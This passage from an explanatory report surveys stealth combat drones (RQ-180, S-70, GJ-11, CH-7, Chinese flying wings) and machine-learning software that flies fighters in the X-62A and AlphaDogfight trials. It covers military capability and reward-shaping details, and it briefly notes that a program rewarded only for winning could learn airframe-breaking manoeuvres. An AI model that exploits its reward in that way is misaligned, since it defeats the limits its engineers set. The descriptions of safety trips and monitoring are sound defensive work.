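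Its mission is also an inference, though a reasonable one. Larissa already hosts Reapers, and military cargo planes flew there in February and March from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the Air Force's main flight-test centre. A stealthy drone with a moving-target radar would be well suited to finding Iranian launchers. Cantwell, the former Reaper pilot, told the magazine that such drones fill a gap between Reapers and satellites because they can stay over defended territory, look from several angles and return at unpredictable times.

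Trevithick and Rogoway think the RQ-180 could probably fly almost directly over most Iranian defences without fear of being shot down. The fourth-root rule is a reason for some caution. A drone at 18,000 metres is only 18 km from a radar directly below it. To stay hidden from a radar that detects ordinary aircraft at 300 km, it would need a cross-section about 77,000 times smaller than that of an ordinary aircraft. A thousandfold reduction would let it pass undetected about 50 km to one side, close enough for a good view, and it could pass closer to weaker radars.

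Nobody outside the programme knows how many RQ-180s exist. The Aviationist reports an estimate of about 18 production aircraft in addition to the nine test models. Trevithick and Rogoway see no sign of the hangars and other buildings a large fleet would need, and suspect that the Air Force may have scaled back the programme in favour of satellites. TWZ's *Global Hawk Retirement Points Again To RQ-180 Waiting In The Wings* presented the plan to retire the Global Hawk as a sign that a stealthy successor was close, but the retirement has since been delayed by years.

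### S-70: a stealth drone its own side shot down

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine saw two aircraft leaving white vapour trails, which radar stealth does not hide. One fired a missile at the other, a Russian S-70, whose wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground. The attacker was probably an Su-57, Russia's stealth fighter, though Jennings notes in *Ukraine conflict* that the video does not prove it.

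The S-70 is a jet-powered flying wing with a wingspan of about 20 metres. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* gives its weight as more than 20 tonnes. It first flew in 2019, and Russia intended it to strike targets alone or alongside the Su-57. Investigators found parts of a glide bomb in the wreckage of one downed in Ukraine, a sign of operational trials according to TWZ's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter*.

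The operators most likely lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. British military intelligence thought the operators had first exhausted their attempts to recover it, Forces News reported. Analysts told the BBC that Ukrainian jamming might have cut the link. A former Pentagon official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* said Russia could have staged the incident to mislead its enemies, but considered this unlikely. Neither government gave an official explanation.

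A lost link alone should not have caused this, since even a Reaper normally has a preset route home. Either the S-70 had no working return procedure, or something else failed as well, such as the flight computer or satellite navigation in a heavily jammed area. Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine* (2024) notes that a Russian defence official had promised artificial intelligence and autonomous attacks for the S-70.

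The wreckage did not look very stealthy either. A Ukrainian aviation expert pointed to the round engine nozzle and many rivets, which radar can pick up, and the former Pentagon official saw no obvious advanced stealth technology. But the aircraft appears to have been an early model. Russia showed a version with a hidden exhaust in 2021, according to TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). The wreck is therefore weak evidence about the later design.

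A defence official involved with Quartz once said that if one of those drones had crashed, "we would have had to bomb it". Russia likewise used a missile to destroy one of its own S-70s, but Ukraine still recovered an outer wing and most of the engine. Russia was thought to have built about four early S-70s. Its officials had promised series production by 2024, but Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik* found no visible sign of it in July 2026.

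### X-47B and nEUROn: successful tests, no fleet

Western countries had flown similar aircraft years earlier. The American X-47B grew out of a joint Air Force and Navy programme that ended in 2005 because the two services wanted different things, according to MilitaryLeak's *Northrop Grumman RQ-180 Stealth Reconnaissance Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Sighted* (2026). The Navy continued with a drone for aircraft carriers.

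In July 2013, software landed an X-47B on a carrier at sea, one of the hardest manoeuvres in aviation. On a later approach that day, the aircraft detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, broke off the landing and diverted to an airfield ashore. The S-70 needed to do roughly the same.

The X-47B did not lead to a fleet because officials in Washington could not agree on the next aircraft's purpose. Some in Congress wanted a stealthy long-range bomber, while the Navy leaned towards a cheaper surveillance drone. In 2016, the Pentagon settled on a tanker to refuel crewed fighters, which became Boeing's MQ-25. A tanker has little need for stealth because it stays away from enemy air defences.

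Europe's nEUROn stealth drone first flew in December 2012. France's Dassault led the project with companies from five other countries. Their governments paid for a single aircraft, mainly to learn how to design one, and had no plans for a fleet. Britain and France then planned a joint combat drone but abandoned it before building a prototype. In October 2024, France announced a stealth drone of its own that draws on nEUROn and will accompany the Rafale fighter. France plans to put it into service in the 2030s.

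## China's stealth drones: GJ-11, CH-7 and larger flying wings

The X-47B and nEUROn remained test aircraft, but China's first comparable drone, the GJ-11, now appears to be in service. It flew soon after them, and China is now flight-testing several larger types.

China publishes little about these drones, so outside analysts rely on official films, parades, commercial satellite images and photographs taken near airfields. A satellite image can show that an aircraft exists and roughly how wide it is. If each pixel covers half a metre, a 42-metre wing is 84 pixels across, and a two-pixel error changes the estimate by only a metre. Endurance, stealth and software are much harder to judge from pictures, and most figures for them come from the makers or from guesswork.

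### GJ-11

A prototype of the GJ-11 first flew on 21 November 2013, for 20 minutes, according to Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026* (2026). The prototype's engine nozzle was exposed, but a mock-up shown in a Beijing parade in 2019 had a better-hidden exhaust.

Satellite images provided the first good evidence of the GJ-11 away from test sites. TWZ's *China’s Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase* (2025) reported that they showed three of the drones at Shigatse, a busy air base in Tibet, between 6 August and 5 September 2025. Shigatse is about 145 km from the Indian border and almost 3,800 metres above sea level, so crews could test the drone in thin air and close to Indian air defences. TWZ interpreted the deployment as an operational trial.

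In November 2025, the Chinese air force released film of a GJ-11 taking off and flying with two crewed jets, a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, which jams enemy radars. These were apparently the first official pictures of the real aircraft. Chinese state television says the film revealed that the GJ-11 had entered service. TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025) argues that the video alone could not establish this, while The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) suggests the aircraft had been operational for several years.

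On 9 November 2026, state television reported that two operators had hit their target with the first shot in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, gives no date, weapon or target for the strike. The commentator Zhang Xuefeng said the hit meant the drone had achieved combat capability. His claim goes further than the evidence, because one hit in training does not show whether the aircraft can survive against air defences. Still, together with the deployment to Tibet and the official film, the hit makes it more likely than not that the GJ-11 is in limited service.

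Army Recognition gives the GJ-11 a wingspan of 14.0 to 14.4 metres, a length of 11.63 to 12.2 metres, an empty weight of 6,350 kg and a maximum loaded weight of 20,215 kg. Both weights and the shorter length exactly match the figures usually published for the X-47B, so somebody probably copied them. Zhang's estimate of more than 10 tonnes, in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026), is more believable.

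Endurance figures are scarce. Defence Security Asia's *China Deploys GJ-11 “Sharp Sword” Stealth Drones to Tibet* gives an endurance of up to six hours and a combat radius of more than 1,500 km, but cites no source. The two figures are compatible, since flying 1,500 km out and back at 800 km/h would take three hours and 45 minutes, leaving about two hours to search for a target.

### The naval version

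The GJ-21 is a ship-based version of the GJ-11, with a launch bar for catapult takeoffs and a hook to catch a cable on landing. Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (30 October 2026) quoted a navy source as saying that the GJ-21 had taken off from and landed on the Sichuan, an amphibious assault ship of more than 40,000 tonnes.

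China claims that its GJ-21 naval combat drone has flown from the Sichuan, a Type 076 amphibious assault ship. Neither the military nor the state press released a picture of the flight, and the announcement was illustrated with artwork (Satam, 2026). The claim is still plausible. An unofficial photograph from November 2025 shows a GJ-21 in flight with its arresting hook down, and a mock-up appeared on the ship in January 2026 (The Aviationist, 2026). The Sichuan also has the electromagnetic catapult and arresting gear that the drone needs.

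A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone’s takeoff* (2026) said the GJ-21's landing on a ship put China at the world's highest level. The X-47B landed on a much larger ship in 2013. Another commentator thought it "highly likely" that the GJ-21 lands with automated help, sensing the ship's movement and adjusting its approach. He was evidently inferring this, and the navy has not described the system.

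### CH-7

The China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, part of a state-owned space and defence group, developed the CH-7 and hopes to export it. The CH-7 is a flying wing like the GJ-11, but its wings are long and narrow for endurance.

On 15 December 2025, state media released film of the CH-7's "first flight" without saying when it took place, and it was probably not the aircraft's first. On 11 November, somebody on the ground had filmed what appears to be a CH-7 flying with two tail fins, which test engineers may have added for stability. The aircraft in the official film had no fins, but it had patches where fins might have been attached. The Aviationist's *China’s CH-7 Flying Wing Drone Conducts First Flight* (2025) says it may have been the same airframe or a second prototype. The official film might also have been shot well before its release, because state media had earlier reported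 that the CH-7 was due to complete development in 2024.

The makers say the CH-7 taxied, took off, followed its planned path and landed autonomously. All of that is ordinary flight autonomy.

TWZ's *China’s Stealthy CH-7 Flying Wing Drone Has Flown* (2025) reports that the CH-7 is 10 metres long, has a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes and can fly for up to 15 hours, but calls these published figures provisional. An engineer on the project told Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, that it could stay up for 16 hours. This is believable because, with an assumed lift-to-drag ratio of 22 and a specific fuel consumption of 0.7 per hour, the jet endurance formula requires fuel to be 40% of take-off weight, compared with 53% in the Global Hawk estimate.

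The CH-7 will probably be used first for reconnaissance, although its makers have called it a combat drone since they unveiled a mock-up in 2018. Pictures of its underside show only faint signs of bays, which look too slim for large weapons. The engineer told Zhao that the drone would find targets by radar, pass their positions to long-range weapons and "eventually" carry munitions itself. Over the western Pacific, it could track a warship and update the course of an anti-ship missile fired from far away, but it would have to transmit repeatedly, which could reveal its position.

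The academy plans to exhibit the CH-7 at the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December 2026, along with the CH-9, a propeller drone that weighs about as much as the Reaper. According to its published specifications, the CH-9 can fly for 40 hours with 490 kg of weapons. On the earlier assumptions, a Reaper with the same take-off weight and weapons would fly for about 25 hours, so the CH-9 would have to be much lighter when empty or much more efficient to reach 40.

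### Two giant flying wings at Malan

China has never acknowledged its two largest drones, so they have no official names. Both first became publicly known through satellite images of Malan, a test base in Xinjiang, in north-western China.

Outside analysts call one of the larger flying wings GJ-X. TWZ's *Large Stealth Flying Wing Appears At Chinese Test Base* found it in an image taken on 14 August 2025 and estimated its wingspan at about 42 metres, slightly more than a Global Hawk's. It has a "cranked kite" shape, with a kite-like centre section and thinner outer wings. In October 2025, an unofficial clip showed what was probably the same aircraft in flight. Dark paint on its underside imitated an ordinary fuselage and wings, apparently to disguise its shape.

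Analysts disagree about what the GJ-X is for. Some Chinese observers call it an uncrewed bomber and others a very large combat drone, while TWZ's *China’s Huge ‘GJ-X’ Stealth Drone Appears To Have Been Spotted* (2025) describes reconnaissance as the most overlooked and probable role. Its size doesn't show which is right, because a large centre section could hold bombs, fuel or a big radar. A clear picture of its underside would help identify its role more than another wingspan estimate would.

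The other giant, WZ-X, is wider still. TWZ measured its wingspan at about 52 metres, almost exactly that of an American B-2 bomber, and Kadidal (2026), in *China's tailless WZ-X UAV conducts flight trials*, gives 52 to 53 metres. Its wings narrow abruptly partway out. The long, thin outer sections suit high-altitude flight, but the abrupt narrowing may produce extra radar reflections. Kadidal thinks the aircraft is for long-range reconnaissance but could not confirm a strike role.

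The analyst Andreas Rupprecht estimates that WZ-X cruises at 18,000 to 20,000 metres and has a range of more than 19,000 km, according to Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *China’s Huge WZ-X Stealth Drone’s Strange Wing Configuration Confirmed*. His estimate remains unconfirmed, but flying that far at the Global Hawk's speed would take about 34 hours. TWZ's *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* (2026) shows both aircraft outside their hangars on 26 March 2026. Both were still in flight tests in September.

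### Uncrewed fighters in the 2025 parade

On 3 September 2025, trucks carried several new jet drones through Beijing. The two largest, which analysts call Type A and Type B, are tailless and about the size of the J-10, a single-engine Chinese fighter. Type B has a sensor under its nose like the one on the F-35, and its air intakes suggest it can fly faster than sound. Official commentary mentioned "unmanned air domination planes", so at least one of them is probably meant to fight other aircraft.

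The Aviationist's *China's New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025) also describes two smaller designs. One resembles the FH-97, which its makers had shown in so many forms that some observers suspected a marketing exercise. The parade version looks designed to carry missiles that other aircraft would aim.

The new drones bore serial numbers used by an air force brigade in western China, and sources differ on what this means. Chinese Military Aviation's *UAV/UCAV III*, on an enthusiast's website, says Types A and B are already in service. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies argues that the redesign of the FH-97-like drone suggests large-scale deployment. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* that the brigade probably had small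 numbers for testing or training. He saw no sign of them in front-line units in the east or south.

Dahm's reading fits the evidence best. A redesign is as consistent with continued testing as with mass production. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether Types A and B were real aircraft, although details such as an open access panel suggested they were. Satellite images have since frequently shown a similar fighter-like drone at Malan.

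| Aircraft | Estimated size | Estimated endurance | Likely role | Source of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | wingspan 14.0–14.4 m, over 10 tonnes | up to 6 hours | strike and reconnaissance | Army Recognition; Zhang in Global Times; Defence Security Asia |
| CH-7 | length 10 m, 10 tonnes | 15–16 hours | reconnaissance, perhaps strike later | TWZ; Zhao |
| GJ-X | wingspan about 42 m | no public estimate | disputed | TWZ |
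| WZ-X | wingspan 52–53 m, length 13–14 m | about 34 hours, if the range estimate is right | reconnaissance | Kadidal; Rupprecht in Newdick and Rogoway |
| Types A and B | about the size of a J-10 fighter | no public estimate | air combat, perhaps strike | TWZ |

### Flying with crewed fighters

The November 2025 film is China's best-known evidence that its drones can work with crewed fighters. On the soundtrack, a controller tells the J-20 pilot that the GJ-11 has reached position six, and the pilot replies that cooperation is established. The three aircraft then fly in formation.

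The film does not show who or what controlled the drone. The Aviationist notes that it may have flown autonomously until the J-20 pilot took over, or been controlled by operators on the ground. The pilot may also have had no control over it. In at least one shot the GJ-11 flies in front, so the two crewed jets could have kept formation by adjusting to a drone that was only following its route. A convincing demonstration would show a pilot giving the drone a task and the drone changing its behaviour.

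China intends its pilots to control drones. In 2022, state television showed an animation of a two-seat J-20 directing three GJ-11s. The state-run China Daily has since acknowledged that the second crew member's work includes "guiding unmanned aircraft to hit enemy targets". The J-20 in the 2025 film was the single-seat version, whose pilot would have to manage a drone while flying.

Better evidence of actual training comes from *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*, a June 2026 paper by the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. It cites a maintenance worker linked to a J-20 brigade at Wuhu, in eastern China, who claimed that his unit had helped test new methods for J-20s and drones to penetrate defended airspace together. It also cites an October 2024 satellite image of two CH-4 drones beside a J-20 at the base. The paper infers that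 combat units were helping to validate such methods as early as 2024, and that the air force has "likely" made significant progress.

Joint training is likely but not certain, and the paper allows for other explanations. The CH-4s parked with the J-20s could have been visiting Wuhu for unrelated work, or playing the enemy in an exercise. The CH-4 is also a slow propeller drone, very unlike the GJ-11, and could not keep up with a J-20 on its way into defended airspace. If the two did train together, the CH-4s may have stood in for faster drones while crews practised using data links and dividing up tasks. The worker's claim is more informative than the image, but it is one man's account of his own unit.

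A year earlier, the same institute had been more cautious. After surveying Chinese academic papers, it judged that neither drone swarms nor teaming with crewed aircraft was "fully realised", and that swarms would probably be ready first, FlightGlobal reported. It found no public evidence that any of the prototypes was fully operational with line units, according to The Washington Times (2025). The two assessments are compatible, because a brigade can test tactics years before ordinary squadrons receive the drones.

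In November 2026, the Chinese expert Song Zhongping told Global Times that crewed aircraft and drones could work together in two ways. In the simpler one, a crewed aircraft directs drones to scout, attack or guide weapons further away. In the other, drones accompany fighters into air combat as real wingmen, which requires highly advanced AI. Song said such wingmen were still under development and "not yet a reality".

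### Autonomy and human control

Chinese public statements promise extensive autonomy. The parade commentary described drones that could "automatically coordinate", and state media said the more advanced ones would be able to strike without human guidance. A company in the same state group as the CH-7's maker is due to show new mission software, Hongshan, at Zhuhai. The 2024 version demonstrated coordinated swarm flights. The new one is supposed to link drones with uncrewed ground vehicles and boats and use AI to complete several tasks (Liang, 2026, *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*). These claims were made ahead of a trade show, without published test results.

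Writers in Chinese technical journals are more sceptical. According to CNA (2025), an American research organisation, they worry that hills, smoke or dummy targets can fool sensors in cases where they would not fool a human eye. They also write that China's autonomous technology is inadequate, so its drones may respond badly to an unfamiliar situation or attack. Pairing drones with crewed fighters partly addresses this problem by keeping a person close enough to notice when the software is wrong, but it also gives an enemy a data link to jam.

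The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* describes a long-term effort to turn the PLA from a force of people supported by machines into one centred on uncrewed systems.

For now, people are closely involved in flying the GJ-11. State television says its operators control the entire flight from a cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front, and send commands to adjust the drone's attitude, the angle at which it flies. Like any flying wing, it still needs a computer to keep it steady, but the operators' role sounds closer to that of a Reaper crew than to that of a fighter pilot who assigns a task to a drone wingman and lets it work on its own. The reports also credit the two operators with the first live-fire hit but don't explain how they chose the target or what part software played.

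Public accounts of the GJ-11 emphasize human control, and at the UN China has supported a ban on a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons. TWZ wrote in 2025 that China "appears to have far fewer qualms" than the United States about letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but it offered no evidence. The technical journals do give some reason for concern, because the objections CNA found in them are mostly that the software doesn't work well enough, and those objections would weaken as the software improved.

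## The X-62A test jet: machine-learning software that flies a fighter

A drone that serves as a fighter pilot's wingman needs software that can manoeuvre against other aircraft with few instructions. China has published little about how well its software does this. The most detailed public record comes from the X-62A, an American F-16 fighter modified so that machine-learning programs can fly it with safety pilots in the cockpit.

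The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, sponsored the best-known of these flights under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The software learned to fight in simulators, and DARPA first tested the method in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 tournament of simulated dogfights.

### How a program learns to dogfight

In a dogfight, two aircraft fight within sight of each other, and each pilot usually tries to get behind the other. Engineers can write rules for this, but doing so is slow and the rules rarely cover everything an opponent might do. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step, the program receives data about the situation and chooses an action, and the simulator returns a number called the reward. The aim is to find the policy, or function from situations to actions,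 that earns the most reward over time (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, 2024).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked for the runner-up, a program built at Lockheed Martin. The program received the speed, attitude and height of both aircraft, the distance and direction to the opponent, and details of its own aircraft such as thrust and fuel. It set four controls fifty times per simulated second: the ailerons to roll, the elevator to pitch the nose up or down, the rudder to swing the nose sideways, and the throttle.

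The simulator scored damage. An aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent within one degree of its nose at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 910 metres):

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

A second at a range of 1,000 feet therefore did four times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

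An untrained program rewarded only for damage would learn almost nothing. A cone that reaches one degree either side of the nose covers about one 13,000th of all directions, so an aircraft flying at random would hardly ever score. The engineers therefore used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to a win and penalties for behaviour that tends to lead to a loss. The penalty for flying low rose from close to zero at 1,400 feet to 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200, so the program learned to pull up well before it reached 1,000 feet.

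### Three policies and a selector

No single policy did best from every starting position, so the engineers trained three. The "control zone" policy tried to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent could do little about it. Two "shooter" policies attacked from any side. The difference comes from the points each policy earned for its position, before any points for hitting or being hit:

| Position | Control zone | Both shooters |
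|---|---|---|
| behind the opponent, nose pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| head-on, nose pointing at it | −1 | 0 |
| opponent directly behind | −1 | −1 |

The shooters scored as much for a head-on attack as for one from behind. The aggressive shooter earned more for close hits, about 3.7 points at 1,200 feet against 2.2 at 2,700. The conservative one earned about 2.9 at either distance, so it tended to keep a steady aim instead of closing in.

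Ten times a second, a fourth policy, the selector, chose which of the three would fly. Its reward was close to the simulator's damage score, so it learned which policy was most likely to win from the current position.

The program trained on a curriculum that began with easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning often enough, the engineers added harder ones, including its own earlier versions, and then matched it most often with the opponents it had the most difficulty beating. Each of the three lower policies took up to a month to train.

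The method worked, but the final version of the program still lost 57 of 300 test fights against an early version of itself and two single policies. It won 191. The first version with a selector had won 157 and lost 105.

One training shortcut probably hurt the program in the tournament. To give the shooters more practice, the engineers had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. In the final, the program often broke off its attack inside 800 feet to set up a better position, while its opponent kept shooting and won. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health had led it to learn tactics suited to a longer fight.

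The same program produced outputs that differed by around a millionth from one graphics processor to another. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places.

### Five wins in a simulator

Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won the tournament. On 20 August 2020 its program beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, in all five fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and never hit the program's aircraft. Lockheed Martin's runner-up also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, so Heron's score was probably not due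 to luck.

But the simulation favoured the programs. Aviation Today (2020) noted that Heron's program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. Banger had to track the opposing aircraft through a virtual-reality headset, which showed an icon pointing towards it when it was out of view.

Banger also began by following Air Force training rules that did not apply to the program. These rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and limit the angles for gun attacks. A near miss had no consequences for the program, but a real pilot who misjudges a head-on pass may die. Banger lasted longer in each successive fight, which suggests that part of the program's lead came from surprise. Neither side had missiles, and each faced only one opponent.

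### From the simulator to the cockpit

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. That makes it convenient for testing software, because a learning program can send the jet the same commands it sent to the simulated F-16. DARPA had planned to start with small unmanned aircraft but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that programs flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. They fought only simulated opponents, both in dogfights and beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and long-range missiles. Engineers could replace one program with another in minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team had no major issues but found "some differences"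 from the simulations. He did not say what they were.

Small differences between the simulator and the real aircraft can matter. At a range of 3,000 feet, the simulated gun cone extends only about 52 feet (16 metres) either side of its centre. A target crossing at 600 mph covers that distance in 0.06 seconds, or three of the program's control steps. If the real aircraft responds that much later than the simulated one, a turn that kept the target in the cone in the simulator could fail to do so in flight.

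Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the early simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe. A program rewarded only for winning can learn manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft, so engineers added these rules before the live dogfights.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that throughout the ACE flights, the X-62A gave the machine-learning software the opponent's position and movement directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. A combat aircraft would instead have to work these out from sensors that can produce megabits of data every second.

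### Limits that override the program

Engineers can check a conventional autopilot by reading its rules, but they can't check a large neural network this way because nobody fully understands how it produces its commands. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no civil or military way to certify such software for flight-critical systems.

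The X-62A team dealt with this in three ways. It trained and tested the programs to follow safety and combat-training rules. It also confined them to what one Lockheed engineer called a "sandbox" inside the flight controls, with "safety trips" designed to stop commands that would take the aircraft outside its permitted flying range, cause a collision with the ground or another aircraft, or use weapons without authorisation. The safety pilots could also switch the program off.

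Such a safeguard has to predict where the aircraft is going. For example, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second loses about 180 metres if it takes one second to respond, and another 450 metres during a 5 g pull-out. A height limit must therefore act about 630 metres above the minimum height. If it acts too early, it interrupts safe manoeuvres and makes the program easier to beat.

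With these limits in place, engineers could change a program and fly it again within hours without certifying each version. But the limits only cover dangers that someone has defined. Rules for height, speed and distance are easy to write, but a rule for judging whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile is much harder.

### The 2023 dogfights

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) describes how the team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 mph, probably their combined speed. On a collision course, they would have hit each other 1.1 seconds later. The safety pilots did not have to take over, and the programs broke none of the training rules.

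Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the outcome of the X-62A's flights against the F-16 was classified. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) gives no score, and officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the X-62A had won. Hefron told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such programs could be tested safely in air combat. The 5–0 score that many later articles attribute to these flights comes from the 2020 simulation.

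Kendall, then Air Force secretary, came closest to giving a result. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether he meant flights or simulations. Hefron has said the programs consistently beat human pilots in simulation, so Kendall's remark does not establish that they also won in real flights.

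Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021. Brandon Tseng, a Shield AI co-founder, told The War Zone that the company's fighter software wins 99.9% of its fights. That figure means little unless we know which opponents the software faced. For example, Lockheed Martin's 2020 program lost 19% of its test fights against other software but beat a highly trained pilot 5–0.

Kendall attributed the AI's advantage to its reaction time, which he put at a microsecond, compared with a few tenths of a second for a pilot. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, programs could send new commands only every 20 milliseconds, so they could react about ten times faster than a pilot. That is still a large advantage, but a real aircraft also takes time to turn, whether a pilot or software is flying it.

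In May 2024, Kendall flew in the X-62A while software flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 mph, as Copp reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024). Kendall had already said that ACE's success helped persuade him to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

### Missile evasion

Dodging a missile in some ways suits software better than dogfighting, because it requires very fast flying and no judgement about whom to attack. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School defined a missile-evasion scenario, helped train programs for it and flew them on the X-62A.

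Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) reports more than 100 test points, or individual planned trials within the flights, but gives no dates for the flights. The training ran through billions of simulated missions in hours.

The team also tested monitoring software that measured how closely a program's behaviour in the air matched its behaviour in the simulator. Engineers could then recreate a flight on the ground, correct the program and send an update within hours. This could be useful for any drone that relies on machine-learning software, since a growing mismatch would reveal a problem before it caused a crash.

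Lockheed Martin says the evasion skills transferred well from simulation to flight, but it does not report how many of the missiles, presumably simulated, would have missed. Without that number or a comparison with human pilots, readers cannot tell how good the software was.

### Twenty-seven infrared intercepts

In April 2026, the Have Heat project gave the software real sensor data from a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor the X-62A carried to track other aircraft. Across eight flights, the software used the data to fly 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In each, it steered the X-62A into a suitable position for an attack.

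Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that in the earlier dogfights, people locked onto the targets while software flew the aircraft. In Have Heat, the software also locked onto the targets.

Flying an intercept with an infrared sensor is harder than with radar because the sensor alone measures direction but not distance. The aircraft can estimate distance by moving sideways and measuring how much the target's direction changes. If it moves 2 km and the direction to a stationary target shifts by 5.7 degrees, the target is about 20 km away. The calculation is harder when the target is moving, and the software may have to choose a path that both improves the measurement and leads to the target. Lockheed Martin does not explain how its software obtained the distance.

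The published accounts also omit the number of failed attempts. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded and were independent, the results would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The T-38 was a single, known target, and the accounts do not mention decoys, jamming or other aircraft that the software had to ignore.

### Limits for other companies' software

A parallel project, Have Holidays, tested stronger safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The project also put a program from an outside developer on the X-62A, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

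It makes sense to test safety rules together with programs from different suppliers. A user might set a minimum height, a map boundary or a minimum distance from other aircraft, and these rules should hold no matter who wrote the program. If they do, an air force can change software suppliers without building new safeguards each time. On a drone, the rules would also have to take over some of the safety pilots' job on the X-62A.

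The Air Force has not said which limits it tested, how often the program's commands would have crossed them or whether the rules ever failed. Those details are needed to judge the system, because a limit that was never triggered has barely been tested.

The Air Force will next fit the X-62A with a PhantomStrike radar. Kohler expected the installation and some limited flights by the end of 2026, with fuller tests in early 2027. An earlier request for information, quoted in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), called for software that could control the radar directly, including in combinations of modes that people cannot use.

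The work has also spread beyond the X-62A. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that software was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot can switch between human and software control. The jet is one of a group of F-16s converted under the VENOM programme, which should let engineers test several software programs in the air at once.

### A Swedish fighter over the Baltic

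A similar test with real sensors took place in Europe almost a year before Have Heat. According to Helsing (2025), the German company's program Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Helsing's Centaur AI flew a Saab Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat tests and cued the pilot when to fire. Its inputs were the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders, according to Felstead (2025) in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the weapons were simulated.

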